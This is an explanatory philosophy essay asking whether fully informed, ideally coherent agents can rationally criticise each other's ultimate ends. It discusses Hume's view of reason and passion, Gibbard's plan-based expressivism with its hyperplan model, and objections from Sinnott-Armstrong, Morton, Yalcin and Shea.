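# Can Fully Informed, Ideally Rational Agents Rationally Criticise Each Other's Ends?

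## What would it mean to criticise an ultimate end rationally?

An ultimate end is something a person wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Nearly everyone grants that reasoning can show a person that she has her facts wrong, or that her plan will not get her what she wants. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can rationally criticise her ultimate ends when her facts are right and her plan works. The dispute matters in moral philosophy because it bears on whether a cruel person is making any kind of mistake. It also matters in the theory of rational choice, where theorists mostly take an agent's aims as given and study how well she pursues them.

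Two imaginary agents, Ruth and Victor, agree on every fact and never reason badly. Ruth wants other people to flourish, while Victor wants them to suffer for its own sake. He does not think that suffering will improve them or that they deserve it, and he is not after the pleasure of watching, since he would want it just as much if he never heard of it. He knows what agony is like for the person in it, because that is one of the facts he and Ruth agree on. Both have consistent aims, and plans that serve them. Can either of them rationally criticise what the other wants, or can they only oppose each other?

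### Ultimate and instrumental ends

People want most things for the sake of something further. David Hume illustrates this in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), with a man who exercises to stay healthy. The man wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. He may also want health because his work requires it, and want to work because it earns him money, which buys pleasure. Hume argues that such a chain has to stop somewhere. If the man wanted each thing only for the sake of the next, there would be nothing to make him want any of them. Exercise, health and money are instrumental ends here, while avoiding pain and having pleasure are ultimate ends. Hume thought it absurd to ask for a reason beyond these. The regress argument alone, however, shows only that some ends serve no further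 end. It doesn't settle whether those ends can be supported or criticised in some other way.

People who seem to criticise someone's ends usually leave her ultimate ends unchallenged. Suppose a woman tells her friends that she plans to move to the coast. One points out that the town is wet and grey for most of the year, not sunny as she had pictured. Another notes that her new job there will keep her on the road all week, so she will hardly see the sea. A third asks about her father, who is ill and lives inland, and whom she wants to look after more than she wants a view. All three may be right, and she may give up the move. But they have pointed out a false belief, a poor means and a conflict with something she wants more, without saying that she is wrong to care about sunshine, the sea or her father's comfort.

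Philosophers use starker versions of the same cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes one person who wants health above all but, out of habit, intends to light a cigarette, and another who wants a gin and tonic but is about to mix tonic with petrol, believing it is gin. A critic can help both of them without questioning their ultimate ends. The entry also describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. He is not mistaken about the button, and he has no stronger desire that conflicts with starting the war. As with Victor, if anything is wrong with his wanting the war, the fault must lie in the desire itself.

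### Hume's position

Hume also gave the most famous statement of the view that such a person cannot be criticised rationally. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argues that something can conflict with reason only by being false, and can be false only if it represents the world as being some way. Beliefs represent the world, but in Hume's view passions, his word for both desires and emotions, do not. A man's anger no more represents anything than his thirst or his height does, so it cannot be false or conflict with reason.

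Hume draws the consequence in deliberately outrageous terms when he says that it is not contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...". Nor, he adds, is it contrary to reason for a man to accept his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest discomfort, or to prefer what he himself admits to be his lesser good. Readers who stop at the first example often take the passage for a defence of selfishness, but on Hume's view reason supports prudence no more than it supports benevolence.

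Hume allows that people may call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief, as when someone fears a thing that does not exist, or when it leads them to choose means that will not work. Even then, he says, the fault lies, strictly speaking, in the judgement and not in the passion. If I long for a fruit because I expect it to taste delicious, the longing goes once you convince me that it does not. Hume returns to the fruit in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a later section of the *Treatise*, where he insists that a man can be wrong only about how it tastes and how to reach it. Victor's full knowledge rules out both errors, so on Hume's account reason has nothing left to correct.

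Hume could still object to people like Victor. In the same section of the *Treatise*, he writes that "Actions may be laudable or blameable; but they cannot be reasonable or unreasonable". He thinks that people do condemn cruelty and are right to, and that the condemnation comes from sentiment. Millican's *Hume's Ethics* (2023) points out that Hume was neither a moral sceptic nor an irrationalist, and that he gave reason a large role in working out moral principles. But he denied that condemning an end amounts to convicting someone of an error of reason.

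Later philosophers adopted a looser version of this position, which they now call the Humean view. On this view, reason can assess means and the coherence of attitudes, but not ultimate ends taken by themselves. Reason has a somewhat larger role here than Hume gave it, because attitudes can conflict even when no belief is false.

### Structural and substantive rationality

The word "rational" has two different senses. Structural rationality is coherence among an agent's own attitudes, whatever their content. A standard example of incoherence, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), is someone who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that she must get on her bike now to do it, and does not intend to get on her bike. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons there are, including reasons for and against ends. A man who stakes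 his life savings on a horse race may be perfectly coherent, but people who call him irrational mean that there are strong reasons against doing it.

A critic can charge someone with incoherence without taking a view on the attitudes involved. Suppose someone believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income tax is legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that a left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist would both find him incoherent, though they would tell him to give up different beliefs. Likewise, two people who disagree about whether a project is worth anything can agree that someone who adopts it but refuses to take the steps she knows it requires is incoherent. Charges of substantive irrationality are not neutral in this way, because the critic has to rely on a view about what there is reason to want.

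Having a pointless aim and having intentions that don't fit together are separate failings, and one person can have both. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip (2021) describe Talia, who intends to count the blades of grass in her garden. She gets no great pleasure from it, it serves no other purpose, and it keeps her from better things. Many people would already call that irrational. But Talia also knows she must keep a running tally to finish the count, and she cannot be bothered to keep one. This seems to be a second fault, and it can hardly be that she is ignoring a good reason to keep the tally, because a pointless count gives her none. The fault is that her intentions don't fit together. If she started a tally, they would, but her aim would still be pointless.

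Talia is modelled on a character of John Rawls's, a man who wants nothing more than to count blades of grass. Piper's *Hume on Rational Final Ends* cites him as someone whose end strikes us as irrational "in some further, unexplicated sense", alongside Howard Hughes, the reclusive millionaire who spent his last years lying drugged in a dark room watching old films. Most readers share the intuition that something is amiss, but it is hard to say what without appealing to a false belief or a hidden conflict.

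Some philosophers would not call any of this a question about rationality. They use "rational" only for coherence and discuss substantive matters in terms of what a person ought to do or has most reason to do. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since someone who uses the word in this narrow way will call Victor rational but can also say that he has strong reason to want something else.

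### Three kinds of criticism

Suppose Ruth tells Victor that he ought not to want other people to suffer. She could be making any of three kinds of criticism, each of which needs different support.

Shared-standard criticism shows that an agent fails by a standard she already holds. The standard may be one of her own values or coherence itself, provided she cannot dismiss it as someone else's. The smoker who most wants health is open to this criticism, and so is Talia with her missing tally. People have the best chance of winning an argument with this kind of criticism, because the person criticised already accepts the premise. To use it on Victor, Ruth would have to find something in his own outlook that counts against his end.

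In own-standard criticism, a critic judges an agent's end by norms that the critic accepts but the agent may reject. Hume illustrates this in the *Enquiry* by contrasting Oedipus with the emperor Nero. Oedipus killed Laius without knowing that Laius was his father, so his mistake was one of fact. When Nero had his mother Agrippina killed, he knew who she was and every other circumstance of the deed. Hume thinks we detest Nero because we feel sentiments of duty and humanity to which flattery and a long run of crimes had deadened him, not because we notice some relation he had overlooked. Ruth can judge Victor in this way even though he is indifferent to her norms.

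Reasons-based criticism is more ambitious. The critic claims that the agent is ignoring a reason that holds regardless of the agent's desires. Bernard Williams called such reasons "external" and rejected them. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), he opposed Kant, who held that knowing an act is right gives a person a reason to do it, without help from any desire. Williams accepted only "internal" reasons, which he ties in *Internal and external reasons* to what he calls the agent's subjective motivational set. If Ruth's criticism is reasons-based, she is telling Victor that he has overlooked the fact that other people's agony counts against his end, and would do so even if nobody's norms gave it any weight.

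The own-standard critic and the reasons-based critic might both say "there is nothing to be said for wanting that", but they disagree about what would make that sentence correct.

None of these is the same as persuading Victor to change, because a criticism succeeds if what it alleges is true, whether or not he changes. Hume advises anyone who wants to push a man into action to work on his inclinations and leave what people call his reason alone. He thought that eloquence works by presenting objects in their liveliest colours, and that politicians with news to break know to stir up curiosity first. A gifted speaker using such methods, or a drug, might turn Victor into a philanthropist without showing that anything was wrong with his old end. The same methods could have turned Ruth into someone like Victor. A criticism can also be sound and have no effect. Hume remarks in *Of the General Principles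 of Morals* that when reasoning was never the source of a man's opinions, it is vain to expect much from logic that does not speak to his affections.

We therefore need to clarify the claim that "no rational criticism of ultimate ends is possible" before accepting or rejecting it. Applied to shared-standard criticism, it means that a coherent agent's ultimate ends never conflict with her own commitments. That sounds almost true by definition, but it would be false if every agent, simply by having preferences or by acting, took on some commitment that an end like Victor's violates.

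Ruth can plainly judge Victor, so when the claim is applied to own-standard criticism, it must mean that her verdict has no rational standing and that in giving it she merely reports which side she is on. People who agree that she can condemn him may disagree sharply about whether her verdict has rational standing. Allan Gibbard's theory of planning is one attempt to explain what such a verdict could be beyond a report of which side she is on.

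Applied to reasons-based criticism, the claim is that all reasons for or against ultimate ends depend on what people desire. This is a broad thesis about what reasons are, and facts about coherence don't settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality contrasts desire-based theories, on which the madman with the button ought to press it, with value-based theories, on which he presumably ought not. Proponents of both can agree that he is coherent. The entry also warns that even if all deliberation is about means, it doesn't follow that nobody can criticise a person's ends. Even on a desire-based theory, one can criticise a man for pursuing something other than what he most wants for its own sake.

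The kinds of criticism also differ in how they treat the two agents. If coherence is the only shared standard, Ruth and Victor both pass. Own-standard criticism doesn't separate them either, because Victor can condemn Ruth's kindness by his norms as easily as she can condemn his cruelty by hers. Reasons-based criticism could separate them. If other people's suffering is a reason against wanting it, whatever anyone desires, then only Victor is missing something.

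### Why philosophers idealise the agents

Real people are not like Ruth or Victor. Those who want terrible things tend to have false beliefs about their victims, or other desires that conflict with the cruelty, and a critic can work on these for a long time without reaching their ultimate ends. Philosophers idealise for much the same reason that an experimenter holds other variables fixed. They give both agents full information, which means that the agents know every relevant non-normative fact and, in most versions, grasp it vividly. They also make both agents ideally coherent, so that their beliefs, preferences and plans are all consistent with each other (decision theorists state the requirements on preferences as a set of axioms). Any disagreement that remains cannot be due to ignorance or incoherence.

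Hume had used the device himself. He says that until we know whether a dead man was the aggressor, we cannot tell whether his killer is guilty, so we have to withhold our verdict and find out. Once we know every circumstance, "the understanding has no farther room to operate", and any blame that follows comes from the heart. Someone who believes in reasons-based criticism can accept the same set-up but conclude that something other than our understanding of ordinary facts must be able to go right or wrong.

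Full information also removes a complication about reasons. Reasons can depend on the facts, on the evidence or on the agent's beliefs, and these can support different actions. Fogal and Worsnip discuss a drinker whose barman has served him petrol as gin and tonic, and it looks and smells like gin and tonic. The facts give him reason not to drink, but his evidence supports drinking, and it would be odd to call him irrational for taking a sip. Victor's beliefs about ordinary facts match his evidence, and his evidence matches the world, so he cannot claim that a reason was hidden from him in the way the petrol was hidden from the drinker.

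The idealisation has to be worded so that it doesn't decide the question in advance. Full information therefore covers only non-normative facts. If "every fact" included the fact that suffering is bad, supposing there is such a fact, Victor could not know everything Ruth knows and still see nothing against his end. Similarly, "reasons flawlessly" means only that Victor is coherent. If it meant that he is substantively rational, calling him flawless would already concede that he has made no mistake about what to want.

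Even with these restrictions, the story assumes that Victor could learn everything, become perfectly coherent, and still want what he wants now. Some philosophers doubt that he could. They hold that all fully informed, ideally coherent agents would come to share some ultimate ends. If they are right, an agent who still wanted everyone to suffer must have missed a fact or a contradiction.

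## How does Gibbard's argument run?

Allan Gibbard, an emeritus professor of philosophy at the University of Michigan, has a theory of normative judgement that allows for agents like Victor. Discussions of his work often use two invented characters as examples of such agents. An ideally coherent anorexic would rather starve to death than be plump enough to stay alive. She sees her body accurately, knows what starvation will do to her and has no stronger wish that conflicts with starving, so she is not a portrait of anyone with the illness. An ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, aims at other people's suffering, as Victor does. On Gibbard's theory, neither character has to have made a mistake of fact or logic, yet people who call their ends irrational are not misusing the word.

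### From accepting norms to making plans

Gibbard is an expressivist, so he explains a normative word by the state of mind of the person who uses it, not by a property that the word picks out. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) he proposed that to call an act rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it. In his sense, someone accepts a norm if she is disposed to avow it when people talk freely about what to do, and if such discussion influences what she does. Sinnott-Armstrong gives two examples in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism* (1993). A woman who smokes out of habit need not accept any norm that permits smoking. But if people discuss famine relief, conclude that they ought to contribute, and contribute to the next appeal because of that conclusion, a norm governs them.

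Expressivists have long had trouble explaining why ordinary moral arguments are valid. Anyone who accepts that killing is wrong, and that if killing is wrong then paying someone to kill is wrong, has to accept that paying someone to kill is wrong. The first premise might express an attitude to killing, but the conditional does not, because people who see nothing wrong with killing can accept it too. If "wrong" got its meaning only from the attitude it expresses, it would mean different things in the two premises, and the argument would be invalid.

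Gibbard's solution was to identify a judgement by what it rules out. A person who judges killing wrong rules out every combination of norms and possible facts on which killing is not wrong. The conditional rules out the combinations on which killing is wrong but paying for it is not. Someone who accepts both has ruled out everything the conclusion rules out, so she cannot consistently deny it.

*Thinking How to Live* (2003) keeps this device but replaces norms with plans. On the newer account, to judge that fleeing is the thing to do is to decide to flee. In *Is Gibbard a Realist?*, Schroeter and Schroeter (2005) explain why Gibbard builds on plans rather than simple desires. A man can have mixed feelings about courting a woman without being at fault, but once he plans to court her, he commits himself to intending nothing that conflicts with that plan. Plans are already subject to a standard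 of consistency, so Gibbard can base a logic on them.

In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, his Tanner Lectures at Berkeley, Gibbard (2006) uses "plan" in a wide sense that covers feelings. A man who had hoped for a piece of cake may resent the friend who takes it, then reflect that she had as much right to it as he did. In judging his resentment unwarranted, he does something much like planning not to resent people in such cases, even though nobody can choose what to feel. On his view, moral judgements are plans of this sort. To think an act morally wrong is, roughly, to think that it warrants resentment from others and guilt in the person who did it.

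People can also plan for situations they will never face, including other people's. Gibbard dislikes asparagus and his wife loves it, but they don't really disagree, because for the case of being her, with her tastes, he too wants to eat it. Ida and Jay, two characters he invents, do disagree. Ida wants a big funeral for its own sake. Jay knows he would want one if he were Ida, but even for the case of being Ida, he does not care whether she gets it. Gibbard treats what a person wants as a question for psychology, and what to want if one is that person as a question for planning. Ruth can therefore imagine being in Victor's situation, with all his desires, and still plan not to act on them.

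Someone may think two options equally good and simply pick one, so Gibbard refines the account by tying normative judgement to the preferences people form while deciding. To think an act okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it. One ought to do an act if doing it is okay and not doing it is not okay.

Critics doubt that judging and planning are so closely connected. Sinnott-Armstrong says that if he were sure nobody would catch him and he would feel no guilt, he could conclude that he is morally required to report his betting income to the tax authorities and still have no motivation to report it. Schroeter and Schroeter also see no incoherence in someone judging an act right and not planning to do it, which people ordinarily call weakness of will. If someone can judge one way and plan another, Victor might agree with Ruth that other people's suffering is a terrible thing to want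 and still pursue it. Gibbard's account rules this out, because an agent who plans wholeheartedly for suffering thereby judges that it is the thing to aim at.

### A model with two worlds and four plans

To define consistency precisely, Gibbard imagines minds that leave nothing undecided. A possible world is a complete way things might be, and a hyperplan is a plan that settles what to do in every possible situation. Together, a world and a hyperplan make a fact-plan pair. An agent in a hyperstate has a view on every question of fact and a plan for every contingency, so her mind fits exactly one such pair. Gibbard names these agents after Greek gods, including Zeus and Hera. Ordinary people have settled far less, so Gibbard represents an ordinary state of mind by all the pairs the person has not yet ruled out.

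In a simple example, a stranger is in pain and someone beside him has a vial. In one world the vial holds a painkiller, and in the other it holds an irritant that would make his pain much worse. Whoever has the vial knows what is in it, so there are two situations to plan for. In each, the possible acts are giving the stranger the vial and withholding it, which makes four complete plans.

| Plan | If the vial holds the painkiller | If the vial holds the irritant |
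|---|---|---|
| A (Ruth's) | give it | withhold it |
| B (Victor's) | withhold it | give it |
| C | give it | give it |
| D | withhold it | withhold it |

Each of the four plans can be paired with either world, so there are eight fact-plan pairs. Someone who learns that the vial holds the painkiller rules out the four pairs that contain the irritant world, but all four plans are still open to her. Other judgements combine fact and plan. "The thing to do is to give him the vial" fits plans A and C in the painkiller world, and plans B and C in the irritant world.

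Suppose a nurse plans to give the painkiller if that is what she has, and then learns that it is. Two pairs remain, the painkiller world with plan A and the painkiller world with plan C. She gives him the vial in both, so her belief and her plan together commit her to giving it. If she also plans to withhold it, she has ruled out all eight pairs. Gibbard calls a set of beliefs and plans inconsistent if no pair of a complete world and a complete plan fits everything in it.

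Ruth and Victor both know that the vial holds the painkiller. Ruth has plan A and gives it to the stranger, while Victor has plan B and keeps it from him. Each fits exactly one of the eight pairs, so each is consistent. They also disagree about what to do if the vial holds the irritant, a situation neither will face. The table records only what they do, but we can add their reasons. Ruth counts the stranger's relief in favour of an act, Victor counts it against, and neither has a further reason for doing so.

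In 1990 Gibbard gave a practical reason to mind being inconsistent in this sense. People need the benefits of discussing what to do, and a person who contradicts herself will find it hard to stay in the discussion and have others take her seriously. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that inconsistent people often have no such trouble. Listeners may not notice the inconsistency, nobody stops talking to a boss or a friend over it, and inconsistent moral views sometimes even seem necessary for success in politics.

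The Tanner Lectures contain a better answer. An inconsistent planner has left herself no complete way to live, like the nurse who crossed out all eight pairs. This explanation covers more cases than the failure of a plan does. If a woman plans to be at home today and also on top of Mount Kenya, and is right that she cannot do both, she will fail to carry out one of her plans. But Gibbard notes that such failure does not explain what is wrong with inconsistent plans for far-fetched situations, such as being Brutus on the Ides of March, because nobody will ever have to carry them out. The better answer matters for Victor because, on the practical answer, nothing would be wrong with his being inconsistent when nobody was listening.

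### The argument in steps

With the model in place, the argument needs three premises.

1. Facts and logic together entail no plan.
2. Ruth and Victor both know all the facts.
3. Each of them has a consistent set of beliefs and plans.

It follows that nobody can use the facts, logic or what Victor already accepts to show him that he must give up his end, so there is no basis for shared-standard criticism. Victor cannot argue Ruth out of her concern for other people either.

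"Facts" still means non-normative facts. The model illustrates the first premise but cannot prove it, because it is built on the assumption that every plan is consistent with every world. Someone who thinks the facts about pain logically settle what to do would deny that plan B is consistent with those facts.

Gibbard supports the premise with an argument from G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher who wrote *Principia Ethica* (1903). Two people could agree on all of empirical science and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake, and the one who was wrong need not have misunderstood a concept or made a logical error. Schroeter and Schroeter describe the related point that people who understand the word "right" perfectly well can rationally doubt any factual definition of it. Gibbard adds a picture of human beings as evolved animals. A full biological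 account of a man who helps someone in need would have to mention his thought that he ought to help, but it would not include a fact about whether he was right to think so. Gibbard acknowledges that not all philosophers accept this picture, and in the lectures he assumes it is correct.

Many of Gibbard's opponents can accept the first premise. Moore did, though he believed in moral facts in addition to natural ones. A reasons-based critic can also agree that the non-normative facts do not entail the reasons she appeals to, so the argument does not undermine her criticism.

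Facts do limit what a plan can look like. People can apply a plan only if it describes situations in factual terms, so they cannot plan to treat factually identical situations differently. As Schroeter and Schroeter explain, Gibbard concludes that Hera, whose plan covers every possible situation, must think that some factual property, perhaps an enormously complicated one, belongs to all the right acts and to no others. Philosophers express this by saying that rightness supervenes on the facts. But the requirement to treat factually identical situations alike does not settle which property it is. Ruth may think it is relieving suffering, and Victor may think it is causing suffering. Schroeter and Schroeter's own example is Andy, who meets the requirement even though his only intrinsic plan in life is to clasp his hands as much as possible over the long run.

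The argument also assumes that being a planner does not in itself give Victor a commitment against cruelty. If it did, the third premise would be false of him. Christine Korsgaard has tried to derive a Kantian morality, and Gibbard examines her attempt in a separate article.

Ruth might still feel that her end has a better basis than Victor's, because it is obvious to her that suffering counts against an act. Gibbard agrees that planning has to rest on intuitions of this kind. If he wonders whether to go out and buy cigarettes, his reasons may stop at the enjoyment of smoking and the suffering it may cause him, much as reasons run out for Hume's man who exercises. For Gibbard, having an intuition is just weighing something confidently on no further ground, even after asking oneself why. He does not take seriously the idea that we see moral facts with an inner eye.

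By this definition Victor has intuitions too. Gibbard calls such judgements "de facto" intuitions, and psychologists could establish that Ruth and Victor both have them. He calls an intuition "de jure" if it is also one to rely on. But whether to rely on it is another planning question, which Ruth and Victor answer in opposite ways, each trusting his or her own intuitions. Gibbard treats the question of which conditions are ideal for judgement in the same way. He argues that every planner has to trust some intuitions, since nobody could plan over time without relying to some extent on earlier conclusions. He adds that this trust should be limited, because intuitions often clash and people then have to revise some of them. Victor has no such clash to resolve, because he is ideally coherent.

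### What Gibbard concludes

In the lectures Gibbard says that his metaethics, meaning his theory of what moral judgements are, "leaves room for any coherent answer whatever" to questions about right and wrong. He still makes moral judgements himself, and gives "It's wrong to torture people for fun" as an example of a moral truth so clear that it seems pointless to state. He then spends two of the three lectures on how to live with others on a basis that nobody could reasonably reject, though he says that nothing in his metaethics requires that aim.

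The 1990 theory treats the word "irrational" the same way. Someone who calls the coherent anorexic irrational expresses acceptance of norms that forbid starving oneself to death for the sake of one's figure. The critic can grant that the anorexic is structurally rational, because she is making an own-standard criticism of the anorexic's end.

Calling something irrational seems to claim more than that one's own norms forbid it, and Gibbard agrees. A teetotaller may accept a norm against drinking without believing that everyone else must accept it. Sinnott-Armstrong explains that Gibbard calls this an existential commitment. To accept a norm as a requirement of rationality, a person must also accept higher-order norms that require people to accept it. So if Ruth calls Victor irrational, she accepts norms that require him, too, to accept the norm against wanting people to suffer.

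Sinnott-Armstrong doubts that this captures the whole claim. Someone might accept a norm against volunteering for any war, and a further norm that requires everybody to accept the first, but regard the further norm as optional. Adding another level raises the same problem again, and he sees no good place to stop. A single norm that covered every level, including its own, might end the regress. But Victor could accept a norm of the same form in favour of cruelty, so Ruth's criticism would have wider scope but still lack a premise that Victor accepts.

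In *Convergence in Plan*, Mark Schroeder (2022) considers how a view like Gibbard's can account for moral agreement. He points out that, given what the words mean, every rational thinker must accept certain normative claims. On Gibbard's theory, these include the claim that rightness depends on the facts, but not the claim that it is wrong to torture people for fun. Schroeder says that people who deny the second claim are evil, not linguistically mistaken. Expressivists therefore need another explanation for why nearly everyone accepts it, and Schroeder sketches an evolutionary one, on which cooperation brought our ancestors a direct advantage and torture for fun did not. This might explain why people like Victor are rare, but it would not show that he is mistaken.

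Gibbard concludes that Ruth has to judge Victor's end from within her own view of how to live, because the facts and the requirements of consistency do not settle the matter. He does not conclude that Victor's end is as good as hers, or that she should put up with it. He also does not claim that either of them has an answer that is valid for everybody. In the lectures, he calls it a difficult issue whether basic planning questions have such answers, and leaves it open.

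### Objections to the model

Someone could accept everything in the model and still deny that it supports expressivism. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines a theorist who treats causal judgements in the same way, so that believing one thing causes another means ruling out various combinations of causal laws and non-causal facts. This theory would explain why arguments about causes are valid, but it would be compatible with the view that causes belong to an independent world. He also thinks that Gibbard overlooks mixed theories, on which a normative judgement both expresses a special state of mind and states a fact.

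Philip Pettit (2006) reviewed the 2003 book from a cognitivist view, which holds that normative judgements are beliefs that can be true or false. In his review, *On Thinking How to Live*, he describes Gibbard as constructing an imaginary psychology that purportedly meets expressivist specifications, then arguing that it is ours. A cognitivist can accept that people think as Gibbard describes but dispute whether such thinking is expressivist.

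Gibbard has moved some way towards these critics. In 1990 he denied that calling something rational states a fact, either truly or falsely. By 2006 he allowed that answers to planning questions may in the end count as true or false, although he would not start his explanation from that claim. A cognitivist can keep the three-step argument, since it concerns only what follows from non-normative facts. But Ruth's verdict might then be a true belief that Victor lacks and that no amount of non-normative information would give him.

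Seth Yalcin offers a version of the model without Gibbard's apparent ambition to reduce normative thought to planning. In *Modeling with Hyperplans* (2022), he also argues that fully decided planners cannot represent everything people think about what to do. Suppose John's puppy and Niko's kitten are both dying of poison. There is only enough antidote for one of them, and it costs too much. Jay knows all this, and he thinks that John ought to steal the antidote for his puppy and that Niko ought to steal it for his kitten. His view seems coherent, even though he knows that they cannot both succeed.

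To model Jay's view, Yalcin takes what Jay believes about the world and considers it from John's position, and then from Niko's. But John and Niko may not believe what Jay believes. The resulting information may therefore include both a fact and the fact that the person in that position does not believe it, and nobody could have exactly those beliefs about herself. Yalcin concludes that hyperplans should apply to bodies of information, including ones that no possible planner could have as her own beliefs. This difficulty does not arise for Ruth and Victor, because each knows everything the other knows.

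Adam Morton finds a related oddity in how Gibbard reasons from hyperstates to ordinary people. Under Gibbard's principle of commitment, a person is committed to a claim if she would accept it in every hyperstate she could reach without changing her mind. In *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, Morton argues that the principle is either false or too weak. He has no opinion on whether the next prime minister of Canada will be a woman, and he believes that he has none. If he only adds beliefs and never drops any, he may end up believing both that the prime minister will be a woman and that he has no belief about it, which a functioning agent would hardly do. If Gibbard therefore counts only the hyperstates of functioning agents, all of those agents would realise that their opinions were complete. The principle would then commit Morton to thinking now that his opinions are complete, which is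 false.

Gibbard could instead admit the peculiar states, or let agents keep track of which beliefs they started with. Morton says the principle would then be true but would no longer give Gibbard the results he wants. An agent might have a settled view about every act, with all the acts she considers right sharing some factual property, and still believe that some right act lacks it. Her general belief would not fit her particular ones, but it would not formally contradict them. So the principle would not show that everyone is committed to the supervenience of rightness on the facts.

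This is a serious problem for what Gibbard says about people who have not made up their minds. It weakens the argument about Ruth and Victor only slightly, because they are already fully decided and nobody has to fill in their opinions to find out what they are committed to. The small model also leaves out beliefs about one's own beliefs, which give rise to Morton's problem.

Morton is also suspicious of using ideal planners as a guide for real people, who often plan around their own limitations. In *Skookumchuck, Kiidk'yaas, Gibbard*, a critical notice of Gibbard's later book *Meaning and Normativity*, Morton (2014) observes that a man would be a fool to go and apologise if he knew he would fly into a rage as soon as he began. Planning on someone else's behalf is harder still. To judge that Julius Caesar ought not to have crossed the Rubicon, a modern person would have to plan for being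 Caesar, with all his information and preferences, including attitudes to honour and his family name that classicists struggle even to sketch.

Morton thinks this leaves Gibbard with a dilemma. If the judgement about Caesar reports somebody's incomplete attempt at such a plan, a complete attempt might have produced the opposite plan. If it is an opinion about what a perfect plan for Caesar would contain, it is a factual claim, not a plan. Ruth can avoid the dilemma because she knows everything about Victor's situation. People who condemn the historical Caligula lack that knowledge of his situation, so their verdicts are either provisional or, if Morton is right, closer to factual beliefs than Gibbard's theory allows.

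## If neither agent is ignorant or inconsistent, can one of them still be wrong?

Ruth's plan covers every situation, including being Victor, and for that situation she plans not to aim at anyone's suffering. Victor plans to aim at it. Gibbard calls this a disagreement in plan. If he is right, Ruth not only dislikes what Victor wants but also disagrees with him about what to aim at in his situation.

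### What turns a difference into a disagreement

People can want incompatible things without disagreeing. Two runners may each want to win the same race, yet agree on all the facts and agree that each should run as fast as she can. People can also disagree when their wants do not clash. Two historians may argue about whether Socrates should have escaped from prison, though neither stands to gain or lose anything from what he did.

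Early expressivists found it hard to explain such arguments. According to Peter Railton's *Expressivism and Objectivity* (2022), the philosopher A. J. Ayer rejected the view that "stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing". On that view, someone who said stealing is wrong and someone who denied it could both be right, since each would be describing his own state of mind. Ayer thought the sentence expresses disapproval without describing it. But he also likened basic moral differences to differences in taste, and Railton asks why a listener with other tastes should feel any pressure to change them.

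C. L. Stevenson, an American with a similar theory, said that speakers in moral arguments give each other reasons, but he counted as a reason any factual statement that the speaker thinks likely to change attitudes. Railton imagines a boss who wants him to submit false invoices and reminds him that he could lose his job. The reminder might well change Railton's attitude, but it doesn't show that submitting the invoices is ethical.

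Gibbard takes Stevenson's idea that people can disagree in attitude and applies it to plans for the same situation. Daskal (2009), in *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, explains why the situation has to include who one is. Suppose Jeremy thinks that a thirsty man should take a drink, and Alice thinks he shouldn't. If Jeremy were planning what to do as Jeremy in the man's position, and Alice what to do as Alice there, one person could accept both plans. On Gibbard's account, they both plan for being the man himself, with his thirst and his character, so nobody could consistently accept both.

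Two people disagree in plan when no single person could consistently hold both of their plans. Two runners who each plan to run hard don't disagree in this sense, because one person can plan to run hard if she is the first runner and to run hard if she is the second. But nobody can consistently plan both to pursue suffering and to avoid it for the case of being Victor.

The test also separates disagreements from differences in taste, like the one between Gibbard and his wife over asparagus. In his *Reply to Commentators* (2022), he contrasts that difference with a delight in torturing people. He demands a change for the case of being someone who has that delight. He also thought it silly that an Australian who abhorred wearing socks with sandals seemed not to regard this as a matter of taste. So whether something is a matter of taste is itself a planning question on which people can disagree.

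People sometimes abandon a disagreement by changing the subject. In *Comic Disagreement*, Lauren Olin (2022) describes how George Bernard Shaw, after a bicycle collision with Bertrand Russell, cycled alongside Russell's slow train and jeered at him from the platform of every station, which apparently did not amuse Russell. In Gibbard's view, someone who calls this funny is proposing that her listeners find it funny too. If they don't, she can retreat to saying that it is funny to her, which is a claim about her own psychology. Ruth could likewise say only that suffering is bad to her. Victor would accept that at once, but they would still disagree about what to aim at if one is Victor.

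It is unclear why Ruth should have an answer to that question, since she will never be Victor. Ordinary people have good reason to think about what others should do, because they learn how to live partly by comparing answers and changing their minds. Ruth and Victor have settled everything, so they have nothing to learn from each other in this way. Their plans still fail the consistency test, but they lack the usual reason to compare them.

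### Judgements that fit together although the acts do not

Alisabeth Ayars defended a simpler kind of theory in 2021, on which judging that Bob should visit his aunt is just deciding that Bob visit her. Shea, in *Why Plan-Expressivists Can't Pick up the Moral Slack*, argues that this theory counts some consistent judgements as inconsistent. Bob has promised to visit his lonely great-aunt in her nursing home this weekend, but his sister Ann knows that he has booked a luxury getaway and won't go. The home allows one visitor per weekend. Ann can sensibly think that Bob should visit and that, since he won't, she should. On Ayars's theory, she has then made two decisions she knows are incompatible. Rewording the second judgement as "Ann should visit if Bob doesn't" does not help, because once Ann learns that Bob isn't going, she can conclude that she should visit while still thinking that he should.

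Shea grants that Gibbard avoids this problem. On Gibbard's view, Ann's judgement about Bob is a plan for what to do if she were Bob, her judgement about herself is a plan for what to do as Ann, and nobody is in both situations at once.

Another of Shea's cases is harder for Gibbard. Claire could drive to the hospital and visit her sick uncle, which would be best, but whenever she sets out she ends up having a massage at the spa next door. She could instead stay at home and telephone him, but she can't do both. Some philosophers, called actualists, compare each option with what Claire would in fact do otherwise. They conclude that she should visit, and also that she should stay at home and call. Possibilists look for the best course open to her and accept only the first conclusion. Since nobody can consistently plan to do both, Gibbard's theory implies that actualists are inconsistent. This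 commits the theory to one side of a dispute within ethics, where most expressivists want their theory to be neutral.

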